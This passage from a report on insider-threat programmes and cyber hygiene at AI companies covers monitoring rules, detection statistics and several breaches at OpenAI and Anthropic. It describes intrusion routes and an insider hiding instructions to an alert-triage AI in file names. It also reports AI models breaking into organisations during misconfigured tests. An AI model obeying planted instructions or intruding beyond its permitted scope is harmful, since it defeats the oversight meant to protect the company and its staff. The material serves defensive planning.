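The programme also needs one senior owner and a few full-time staff, because a group that meets once a month cannot handle alerts that arrive between meetings. The head of security is the obvious choice of owner, provided that a lawyer outside the security team must approve intrusive searches. If the head of IT runs the programme, it may focus mainly on buying software, and its staff would be monitoring the administrators they work beside. The owner should be able to go directly to the board, and a board committee or an outside lawyer should take over any matter that concerns the owner or another top executive.

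Executives need the same monitoring as everyone else, since they have more access and are often exempt from the rules. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that CISA's acting director had recently uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. Nobody suggests that he meant harm, but exceptions like this can expose as much information as a theft.

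Departments can share information without opening their files to each other. The security team can ask personnel staff whether an engineer has resigned, changed projects or declared an outside job in the past three months. Asking for her whole file would also reveal details of her health, pay and divorce. Personnel staff answer only the questions asked, and both sides keep a record of the exchange. A lawyer can decide in advance which questions are allowed, so that nobody has to negotiate during an urgent review.

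### What the 2026 guide covers

In its revised guide, CISA says an effective programme identifies the most valuable assets, assesses the risk from individual insiders, and controls and tracks access. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* adds that such a programme works directly with people who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, to intervene before an incident. The programme may therefore help an employee with debts or a grievance well before anyone suspects a crime.

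CISA's advice on remote work is also useful to AI companies, many of whose staff work partly from home. CISA recommends that employers review their rules for company equipment, paper documents, home internet connections and extra storage devices.

Accounts differ on what the guide covers about AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and SecureWorld both say the guide covers AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today describes broader coverage, including warnings that insiders could poison training data (tamper with it to change how a model behaves), alter a model's parameters or expose secrets through unapproved AI tools. The narrower description matches the wording of CISA's announcement, so Security Today may have reported more of the guide's contents. All three accounts suggest that the guide offers little on AI agents as insiders, so an AI company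 will have to write its own rules for them.

CISA wrote its guide for employers of every kind, and it covers workplace violence and visitor screening at length. The guide is a reasonable starting point for deciding who sits on the insider threat team, but it doesn't describe what normal use of a training cluster looks like.

### Written limits

The company should write down the programme's limits before monitoring starts, because people find it harder to agree on fair rules once they suspect a particular person. The document should name the systems the team may monitor, the harms it is looking for, who may search the records, and when they must delete them. It should also forbid managers from using the records for purposes such as checking who arrives late or who criticised them in a chat channel. Otherwise, staff will reasonably conclude that theft was never the main concern.

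Checking records of activity, such as a log entry showing that someone sent 30 gigabytes to an outside address at 02:10, is much less intrusive than reading the text of their emails. The team could check activity records routinely but need a lawyer's written approval, for a stated reason and a fixed period, before reading the content of any messages.

The law sets further limits, which vary by place. American employers can generally monitor their own systems, but New York has required written notice of electronic monitoring since 2022, and California's privacy law has applied fully to employees' data since 2023. Federal labour law protects staff who discuss pay and working conditions, so spying on those conversations can be illegal. European rules are stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer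 read his private messages without adequate warning. A company with offices in several countries may need a separate policy for each.

### Signals from computers and from conduct

Almost no signal shows theft on its own, but each becomes more useful when the team compares it with how the person has behaved before and how colleagues in the same job behave.

| Signal | Common innocent reasons | What makes it more worrying |
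|---|---|---|
| Large downloads | Handing over work, starting a new project | The files belong to projects the person doesn't work on |
| Uploads to a personal cloud account | Family photographs, ignorance of the rules | Renamed or compressed work files; repetition over months, as in Ding's case |
| Activity at odd hours | Deadlines, travel, long training runs | The badge record and the login place the person in two cities |
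| Deleted logs or disabled monitoring | Software faults, attempts to fix a slow laptop | The deletion follows a large transfer |
| Conduct, such as undeclared jobs or expensive gifts | Forgetfulness, an unclear policy | The person hides it again after a reminder |

Some companies use a much longer list of conduct signals. The internal *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a security software company, has separate categories for job performance, security compliance, technical activity, finances, alcohol and drug use, personal conduct and crime. A wider list covers more honest people, since many have had money problems or a bad year at work. American disability law also restricts what employers may ask about health. An AI company would do better to begin with technical signals and rule-breaking that relates to its secrets, and to use personal circumstances mainly as a reason to offer help.

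### Logs that an insider cannot alter

All of these technical signals depend on logs, which a capable insider may try to change. Li allegedly deleted the logs on his laptop, but xAI's monitoring software had apparently kept a separate record. The simplest protection is to copy each log entry within seconds to a system that the people being logged can't access. Administrators of the main network should not be able to edit or delete the copies, and the staff who manage the copies should not administer anything else.

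A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The system stores h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1)) beside each log entry e_i, where H is the hash function and h_(i−1) is the code for the entry before. Someone who alters entry 500 has to recompute every code from 500 onwards to keep the chain consistent. If the company has stored the latest code elsewhere, such as with an outside auditor, the recomputed chain will not match it.

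The chain reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and it does not help with events the system never logged, such as someone hiding a recorder behind a television. The programme should also log its own searches, because its staff can see more about their colleagues than almost anyone else in the company.

### Decoy files and marked copies

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody needs for their work. Opening it triggers an alert. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Brian Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University write that a decoy should be believable, attractive and easy for a thief to come across, without getting in the way of honest work.

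Decoys are better at catching people who copy a lot than people who know exactly what they want. Suppose an archive holds 2,000 documents, 20 of which are decoys. Someone who opens n documents at random has a chance of roughly 1 − (1 − n/2,000)^20 of opening at least one decoy, which is about 5% for five documents, 64% for 100 and 96% for 300. A researcher who steals only a recipe she helped to write will probably never open a decoy, and in the CERT cases most thieves took material from their own area.

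AI agents are a new source of false alarms, because an assistant that reads a whole repository will open every decoy in it. The company can tell its approved agents to skip the decoys, but anyone who can read those instructions may then learn where the decoys are. A false password has the advantage of triggering an alert only when someone tries to log in with it, so an agent can read it without causing a false alarm.

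Giving each recipient a marked copy helps to trace a leaked document. Elon Musk has described sending Tesla staff an apparently identical email in which each copy had its own pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. Each gap can be single or double, so 13 gaps give 2^13, or 8,192, different copies, enough for a company of 5,000. According to press reports, a similar attempt at Tesla in 2008 failed because the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy to the staff, which gave everyone a version they could leak without being identified.

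Retyping or paraphrasing a document removes such marks, and AI models have made paraphrasing very easy. A mark that survives shows whose copy leaked, but that person may have left the copy on a printer or lost control of an account. The programme should treat the mark as a strong reason to review the leak, but look for other evidence before accusing anybody.

### From alert to case

Suppose an alert shows that an engineer sent 30 gigabytes to a personal storage account on a Sunday. An analyst first reviews the alert with the engineer's name hidden, checking whether the rule misfired, what kinds of files the engineer sent and which asset tier they belong to. If the files are holiday videos, the analyst closes the alert.

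If the transferred files are work files, the alert goes to a reviewer, who learns the engineer's name, compares the transfer with the previous few months, and asks the owner of the data whether the work required it. Personnel staff answer the questions agreed in advance. The reviewer should involve as few people as possible, because a manager who knows about the review may warn the engineer or treat her differently.

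A panel with at least one person each from security, legal and personnel then decides whether to open a case. If it does, the company investigates the individual. The written rules should set the threshold for opening a case. One workable rule requires either two signals that do not share a cause or one that is serious by itself, such as an attempt to copy a full set of weights. The panel writes down its reasons whether or not it opens a case, and the reviewer records any colleague's report that contributed.

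A full set of weights can leave within minutes on a fast connection, so software or a duty officer must be able to block a transfer at once, before the panel meets, and restore the connection later if the reason was innocent. Other alerts can wait longer, but each tier of asset needs a deadline. The 17 days that xAI took in Li's case would be far too long for the most valuable files.

The programme has reason to keep records of closed alerts, because three small uploads over six months may be suspicious together even if each looks harmless alone. But if it keeps them forever, a harmless mistake can stay on someone's record for their whole career. Keeping the records for a fixed period of a year or two, with access limited to the programme's staff, seems a fair compromise.

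### Why most flags are wrong

When thieves are rare, even good monitoring flags mostly honest people. Suppose five of a hypothetical company's 5,000 staff are stealing, and its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. On average it will flag 4.5 thieves and about 50 honest staff, so only about 8% of the people flagged will be thieves.

Odds give the same result. Before any flag, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. A flag is 90 times as likely for a thief as for an honest person (0.9 divided by 0.01), which raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A second check multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first's.

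| Check | Thieves still flagged | Honest people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check, on everyone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Plus an independent check that flags 90% of thieves and 10% of honest people | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |
| Plus an independent check as accurate as the first | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Plus a check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

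The last row is probably closest to what happens when a company buys two similar pieces of software. An engineer who moves a large dataset for a good reason will trigger both a download rule and an upload rule. Asking the data's owner is a better second check because it draws on different information. The second check also clears some thieves, nearly 0.5 on average, and the two checks together miss about one thief in five.

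A signal is more useful the more common it is among thieves than among honest staff. In an invented example, if 30% of thieves and 20% of honest staff work after midnight in a given month, doing so multiplies the odds that someone is a thief by only 1.5. If 40% of thieves and 0.5% of honest staff send more than a gigabyte to a personal account, doing so multiplies the odds by 80.

Checking a smaller, higher-risk group helps as much as improving the detector. Suppose that 750 of the 5,000 staff leave in a year and that four of the five thieves are among them. Applied only to those 750, the original check would flag on average 3.6 thieves and about seven honest people, so about a third of the people it flags would be thieves. This is another reason for the exit review.

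The period over which the company measures false alarms also makes a large difference. If the 1% applies to each month, reviewers will see about 50 honest people a month. At three hours each, those reviews will take 150 hours, which is about one full-time analyst's work. If the flags fell at random, 11% of the honest staff (1 − 0.99^12), or some 570 people, would be reviewed at least once within a year.

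In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the US National Research Council imagined giving a fairly accurate test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only 39 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass. Anyone who sets the threshold for a monitoring rule faces the same choice between missing more spies and flagging more innocent people, and only better information can reduce both errors at once.

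### What detection studies show

Researchers can rarely test detectors on real thefts, because companies keep their logs private and the logs contain few known thieves. Most use invented records instead. The best-known set comes from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the studies of departing employees. *Bridging the Gap* (2013), by Joshua Glasser and Brian Lindauer, describes how it was made. Software generates the logins, emails, web visits and file copies of a fictitious company, and the researchers add scripted thefts.

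One popular version has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, which is 70 times the rate in the example above. With that many malicious employees, 87% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, instead of 8%. A high score on that version is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company would get.

A harder version has 4,000 employees, only five of them malicious. Aaron Tuor and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks on it, training them to recognise each employee's normal behaviour. Their best model ranked the malicious activity, on average, as more unusual than 95.5% of all activity. If the model scores each employee once a day, that average would place about 180 other people above a malicious employee. An analyst who could review 20 people a day would usually not reach the malicious one.

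A 2013 study by Ted Senator and colleagues, funded by the US military's research agency, came closer to real conditions. They used two months of monitoring data from a real company with about 5,500 users, and a separate team inserted staged insider activity without telling them what to look for. The 50 days of individual activity that their software ranked most suspicious were up to 65 times as likely to contain staged activity as days chosen at random. This is encouraging evidence that software can show analysts where to look first. But the thefts were still scripted, and Martin and Mercer consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable state the most dangerous. Such a state could teach its agents to keep to their normal patterns of activity.

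Data is still scarce. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) lists the shortage among the main difficulties of detecting insiders at nuclear sites. No AI company has published what share of its insider threat alerts were correct.

Surveys from security vendors do not show how many of a company's staff are stealing. According to Security Today, CISA cites research that puts the average yearly cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million per organisation and the average time to contain one at 81 days. These figures match a survey that the Ponemon Institute ran for DTEX, which sells insider risk software. SecureWorld repeats a finding that 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. Such surveys often count accidents, such as an email to the wrong address, along with theft, and people with a recent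 incident may be more likely to respond.

### Audits of government programmes

Most public knowledge of how insider threat programmes work in practice comes from the US government, which has required them at agencies with classified networks since a 2011 presidential order. Private firms cleared to hold classified information must also have a programme and appoint a senior official to run it. AI companies without such clearance have no equivalent federal duty.

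In May 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the insider threat programme at the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons. The department set up the programme in 2014, but more than eight years later it had not implemented seven of the 26 minimum standards, according to NY1's *Watchdog urges Energy Dept. to improve nuclear security protections* (2023). Four reviewers, including one of the department's own offices, had already assessed the programme. One of them, NASA, ended its review in October 2021 and cut ties in May 2022, because the department had sent it too little information and responded poorly.

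The causes were mostly organisational. Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal* reports that responsibility was divided between offices, that the department had not worked out how much staff and money the programme needed, and that the contractors who run the weapons sites had no dedicated funds for it. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, including a system for tracking what it did about reviewers' findings.

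An AI company is smaller and can change faster, but it could easily repeat each of these mistakes, for example by giving the job to a committee whose members all have other work. The audit is limited evidence because GAO checked whether the required parts existed, and a department that met all 26 standards might still miss a spy. No public audit has measured how many thefts a programme prevented.

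### Using AI to sort alerts

The volume of false alarms makes AI attractive for the first review of alerts. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems triage almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them, according to Help Net Security. It was also linking some detections to limited automatic responses, while people remained responsible for high-impact decisions. The statement concerned security alerts in general, most of which probably have nothing to do with insiders, and OpenAI published no error rates. It advised other organisations to start with read-only scans and reviews of alerts, and to add live triage and automated action later.

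An AI model that sorts alerts acts as a second check, and its value depends on how independent it is of the system that raised them. If it reads only the logs that triggered an alert, it may repeat that system's mistakes. It can do better if it also has the project schedule, the list of approved transfers and the engineer's past activity, which a human analyst might take an hour to gather.

The main danger is that the model wrongly closes an alert, since nobody may look at it again. People can review a random sample of closed alerts, but a sample will probably miss rare errors. If the model closes 2,000 alerts a month and one of them concerns a real theft, a sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of including it. The company should also plant realistic test alerts and count how many the model closes. An insider might also hide instructions to the model in a file name or document, so the company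 should treat anything the model reads from an employee's files with the same suspicion as text from a stranger.

*Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from INSA, an American association of intelligence agencies and contractors, treats AI output as support for a human decision. It warns of false positives, bias, damage to privacy and insiders who learn to evade detection. INSA also suggests that AI could read staff messages for signs of disengagement or anger. The case for this is weak, because dissatisfaction was a weak signal in the CERT cases and the model would have to read everybody's messages to look for it. The model would also pick out people who complain about safety or management.

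### Fair treatment as prevention

Some theft may be preventable without monitoring. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied an American manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants while a third kept its usual pay. Managers explained the cut at length and with evident regret at one plant, but announced it briefly and unsympathetically at the other. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the one with the poor explanation, and fell again when pay returned to normal.

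The experiment is unusually good evidence because the company randomly chose which of the two plants got which explanation, and Greenberg measured missing goods instead of asking people whether they stole. But it covered only three plants. Factory workers who take tools out of resentment may also have little in common with an engineer who is building a company on stolen designs.

Moore and other CERT researchers applied the same idea to insider threats in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). In a small survey, organisations whose staff felt better supported reported fewer deliberate insider incidents. It is unclear which caused which, since having many incidents may make an organisation a harsher place to work. Even so, explaining a refused promotion properly takes very little effort, and companies have good reasons to do it besides preventing theft.

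### Trust and whistleblowers

Critics of insider threat programmes argue that monitoring can damage the trust on which honest behaviour depends. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples from studies of electronic monitoring at work and found that it slightly raised stress and did not measurably improve performance. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less intrusively. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues (2022), people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. These studies mostly concern employers who measure output, so they may overstate the harm from a programme that looks only for large transfers of secret files.

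Managers can also use monitoring against people who report wrongdoing. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began monitoring the computers of a group of its scientists, whom it suspected of leaking confidential information about medical devices. Some had complained to Congress about how the agency approved such devices. The monitoring software took frequent screenshots and captured the scientists' messages to congressional staff, lawyers and the office that handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. The health department's inspector general later found that officials had not considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate or within legal limits.

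OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024 for what it said was a leak. He said he had only shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies inadequate, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the firing. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but the dispute shows why leak investigators should not answer only to managers whom a leak might embarrass.

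Written rules can help protect whistleblowers from misuse of the programme. They can forbid searches meant to identify someone who contacted a regulator, a lawyer, Congress or an internal complaints channel. They can also require a lawyer's approval before anyone widens a search from one employee to their colleagues. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration might have stopped earlier if they had needed such approval, though a determined executive can pressure a lawyer to give it.

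Independent review makes the limits harder to ignore. Every quarter, a reviewer who answers to the board can compare the log of searches with a confidential list of people who have raised concerns, which the programme's staff must never see. If those people are 2% of the company's staff, about one search in 50 should concern them by chance, so ten in 50 would need an explanation. The reviewer can also publish totals to staff, such as the number of alerts, reviews and cases, and the share that proved innocent.

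The law protects some disclosures but leaves gaps. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to obstruct people who report possible securities violations to the commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but only if their work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Other engineers who notice a danger may have to rely on other laws. Few of these laws protect someone who goes to a journalist.

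The programme's analysts will sometimes come across a protected message while reviewing a transfer. Their instructions should be to stop reading, record that they stopped, and pass the item to an outside lawyer, who can then tell them whether the files went to a regulator or a competitor.

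## Basic security practice against outside intruders

A company can learn what an employee is doing by monitoring their account only if nobody else is using it. An intruder with a stolen login can open anything the account's owner can, and the logs record all of it under the owner's name. Cyber hygiene makes such intrusions harder. Outsiders have gained access to systems or models at OpenAI and Anthropic at least four times since 2023. In the three cases where the method is publicly known, they relied on ordinary weaknesses such as outdated software and a guessable web address.

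### Four break-ins at AI companies

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be an individual without government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The article also reports that the hacker is not thought to have obtained any algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a theft of design details. OpenAI may have been referring only to files. OpenAI has not made public how the hacker got in, but the forum's channels were open to the whole company.

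In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that a few members of a private chat group were using it the same day, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from the names Anthropic had given earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware, the group had learned the naming pattern from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI output. Hackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

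The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said it had used the model regularly, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no sign that the problem had spread to its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The two accounts are compatible because the group claimed to have used the model, not to have copied its weights. Anthropic's own mistakes had led to two leaks the month before, with no intruder involved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes a misconfigured publishing system that revealed Mythos Preview early, and the accidental release of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

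Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* gives the account of Hacktron's researchers, who started from OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from a supplier called Discourse. The forum processed images with an outdated component, so on 25 July 2026 they uploaded a profile picture that corrupted the component's memory and let them run their own commands on the server. There they collected session tokens, which keep a user signed in after the login. OpenAI's sign-in system accepted these tokens outside the forum, so the researchers could take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. They then used a linked GitHub account to reach the shared code repository, submitted a harmless change as proof, and stopped.

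OpenAI agreed with the main points. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that the company fixed the flaw within about 14 hours of hearing about it, reduced what the forum's tokens could do, cancelled the affected ones and paid a $6,500 reward. Updating the image component, limiting the tokens to the forum or unlinking the code from the chatbot accounts would each have stopped this particular attack.

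Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded in 2026, reported its break-in at Anthropic in early October through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its AI agents found weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and in under 12 hours they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral's staff had tried for a few days without success, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic's account in Inc. Russia, a business magazine, was that they spent those days attacking Anthropic's software directly and only then turned to its suppliers' products. The change of target may therefore explain as much of the success as the switch to AI.

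Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached code, weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and hiding part of what it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells security services and benefits from an alarming report. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the breach, since it had filed to sell shares to the public hours before the story appeared.

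Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better. Infobae argues that the laboratories guard their models closely but run their offices like any other firm, and that the intruders got in through the office side. That fairly describes Cathedral's route, but the two sides are less separate than it suggests. Hacktron went from a help forum to source code, and the Slack channels that Cathedral reached included discussions of sensitive model details, according to The Indian Express.

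### How intruders usually get in

Two annual reports describe how intruders get into organisations of all kinds. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 breaches. The 2025 *M-Trends* report covers investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm.

| First step | Verizon, 2025 | Mandiant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 33% |
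| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Phishing means tricking people into giving up a login or running harmful software, usually through a message that imitates a trusted sender. Organisations tend to call Mandiant for serious intrusions, which may explain why software flaws make up a larger share of its cases. Both reports mainly cover 2024, before the AI models Hacktron used existed, so the share of intrusions that involve software flaws has probably grown since.

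Login protection is the routine measure with the best evidence, because large technology companies have counted how many account takeovers it stops. Patching and managed devices have weaker support, mostly from records of past breaches. The evidence for controlling keys, removing unused accounts and checking suppliers consists largely of individual failures. The strength of the evidence does not show how important each measure is, since suppliers had a part in three of the four break-ins.

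### Phishing-resistant login

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a tap on a phone. It stops an intruder who has only the password, but it does not reliably protect against a fake login page, which can also collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds.

Security keys (small hardware devices) and passkeys (the same technology built into a phone or laptop) protect against fake login pages. When an employee registers with a website, the device creates two linked numbers for that site. It keeps one, the private number, and gives the site the other, the public number. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device uses the private number to sign it together with the address of the page requesting the login. The site checks the signature with the public number. A fake page has the wrong address,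 so the device finds no matching key and the employee has nothing to hand over by mistake.

In 2019 Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues, several of them at Google, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to take over Google accounts. They compared how often different login checks stopped the attacker. Google published these figures from its research that year:

| Extra check | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
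|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

All three stopped every automated attempt. Security keys got a perfect score because Google saw no successful phishing of people who used only keys. This does not prove that such an attack is impossible, and people who chose to buy a key in 2019 were probably more careful than most. The accounts were ordinary Google accounts, not those of an AI company's engineers.

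Microsoft's 2023 study, by Lucas Meyer and colleagues, compared business accounts with and without multi-factor login, using accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Specialists reviewed samples to establish which accounts intruders had taken over. The researchers estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of takeover by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked. With a leaked password, about 14 of every 1,000 takeovers that would otherwise have happened would still occur. The study was observational, and organisations that turn on multi-factor login may be better protected in other ways. Google and Microsoft also both sell login products, but the effect is so large that these biases are unlikely to account for most of it.

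In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar phishing texts to staff at Twilio and Cloudflare, with links to fake login pages, which allows a rough comparison of the two companies. Three Cloudflare employees typed in their passwords, but the company required security keys everywhere and the attackers got no further. Twilio lost data belonging to some of its customers.

Intruders commonly get around strong login in two ways. One is to steal a session token, which lets them in without logging in, as the Hacktron case showed. Companies can limit this by making tokens expire quickly, tying them to one device and accepting each only for the service that issued it. The other is to telephone the help desk and claim to have lost the key. Clorox, an American consumer goods company, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its supplier's help desk had given an intruder new passwords without checking who was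 calling. A reset should require at least as much proof of identity as a new employee gives on the first day.

### Trials of phishing training

Many companies also send staff fake phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Grant Ho and colleagues tested this at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, in a study published in 2025. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months.

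Trained employees failed simulated phishing tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The wording of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Most people spent less than a minute on the phishing lesson. Those who finished an interactive version were less likely to fail later, but they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

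A small improvement does little when the intruder needs only one success. Suppose, using invented rates, that each recipient has a 5% chance of giving up a password and the intruder writes to 100 people. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If training lowers the 5% to 3.3%, the chance of at least one success is still 96.5%. The trial measured clicks at a hospital, where staff have different work and habits from AI researchers, but an earlier trial at a large company, by Daniele Lain and colleagues in 2022, also found no benefit from lessons shown after a click. The company would probably do better to spend its training money on security keys, though staff still need to know where to report a suspicious message.

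### Patching, and how AI shortens the time for it

To patch well, a company needs a current list of everything it runs, so that it doesn't overlook any servers. It should give priority to systems that anyone on the internet can reach and to flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA lists in a free catalogue.

Many organisations are slow to fix security flaws. Verizon's 2025 report covered flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the equipment that lets staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days.

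That pace was risky before and is much riskier now. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit (a working method of attack) fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The 2022 figure may be too high. Mandiant, which counted only flaws that attackers used after a fix was available, reported an average of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. The measures differ, but both fell steeply, and Mandiant's began to fall before AI models could write exploits well.

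Individual cases support the shorter figures. According to a Sysdig analysis summarised in the newsletter BagheeraAltered, attackers exploited a flaw in marimo, a programming tool for working with data, less than ten hours after its developers announced the flaw. The attackers worked from the developers' description of it. CNA reports that Hacktron's researchers could not get a reliable exploit from one Anthropic model, but that its successor, Claude Opus 5, produced one in about three hours. The researchers had permission to use a version with fewer restrictions on hacking, so an ordinary customer might have had more trouble.

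The Deep View, another newsletter, reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers now exploit 88% of known flaws within two days of publication. The figure probably covers only the flaws that CrowdStrike saw in attacks, since attackers never use most published flaws.

An example shows how the change affects a patching schedule. Suppose 20 serious flaws a year are announced in a company's internet-facing software, and an exploit for each appears 10 hours later. If the company patches after 30 days, each flaw is open to attack for about 29.6 days. The total is 592 days of exposure a year, so on average between one and two flaws are open at any moment. If the company patches within 24 hours, each flaw is open for up to 14 hours, and the total is less than 12 days a year. If exploits took five days to appear, the 24-hour schedule would leave no exposure.

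A company that wants to patch within a day has to install most security fixes automatically and accept that some will break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Trying each fix first on a small group of machines for an hour or two catches the worst failures. If no fix exists yet, the company can disconnect the affected services, as Anthropic did after Cathedral's report. Anthropic restored them only when the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the vulnerabilities, according to Inc. Russia.

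A company can install security fixes for open-source components immediately but wait a week or two before installing routine releases, so that others have time to notice tampering. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the developer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, hid a back door in two new releases. Organisations that installed new versions at once were the most exposed.

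Patches do not exist for flaws that only the attacker knows about, or for software that the company wrote itself. Three people told Reuters, in the investigation that The Indian Express carried, that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated test environments) where researchers try out new models. They said employees had often changed the tools without anyone testing the result. OpenAI said it now reviews the tools regularly.

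AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large companies so that they could do this before attackers had similar models. An AI company can search its own code in the same way, probably at lower cost than most companies. But it cannot hurry a supplier that takes a month to release a fix, and attackers can study the fix as soon as it is released.

AI attackers have so far often exploited old weaknesses. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests in 2026, they used weak passwords, reused credentials and an exposed debugging page, according to Sophos, a security company. Sophos concludes that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an AI agent. That seems right for those methods, although an agent can make many more attempts in a day than a human can.

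### Managed devices

A managed device is a computer or phone that the company has registered and can update, inspect, lock and wipe. Each one holds a digital certificate, usually stored in a chip that makes it hard to copy. The login system can then refuse any device without a certificate, so a stolen password does not work on the intruder's own computer. Management software also enforces disk encryption and prompt updates, and can block unapproved programs.

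The best evidence for this concerns infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and session tokens from a computer. Verizon examined data that infostealers had collected and found that 46% of the infected machines holding company logins were unmanaged. This figure does not show how much managing a machine reduces the risk, because Verizon did not report what share of all machines holding company logins, infected or not, were unmanaged.

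LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, let only four engineers reach certain backup keys, but one of them worked from a home computer that the company did not control. In 2022 an intruder broke into that computer through an old flaw in a media program, recorded the engineer's master password as he typed it, and eventually copied backups of customers' password vaults.

Managed devices do not protect against someone who controls the device itself, as the North Korean remote workers did.

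### Passwords and keys in code

Programs need credentials to use other services, and engineers sometimes write these credentials directly into code. Anyone who can read the code can then use them. Deleting the line later does not help, because the repository keeps earlier versions. It is safer to store credentials in a separate vault. The program requests a credential from the vault when it runs, and that credential expires within an hour or so. Scanning software can also reject new code that appears to contain a credential.

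Leaked keys often stay valid for years. Research on 64,024 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service found that 88% still worked, with a median age of five years, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. One in six was a root key, which gives complete control of an account. The research accompanied a new product from a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys. The owners may also have left some keys active because the accounts held nothing of value.

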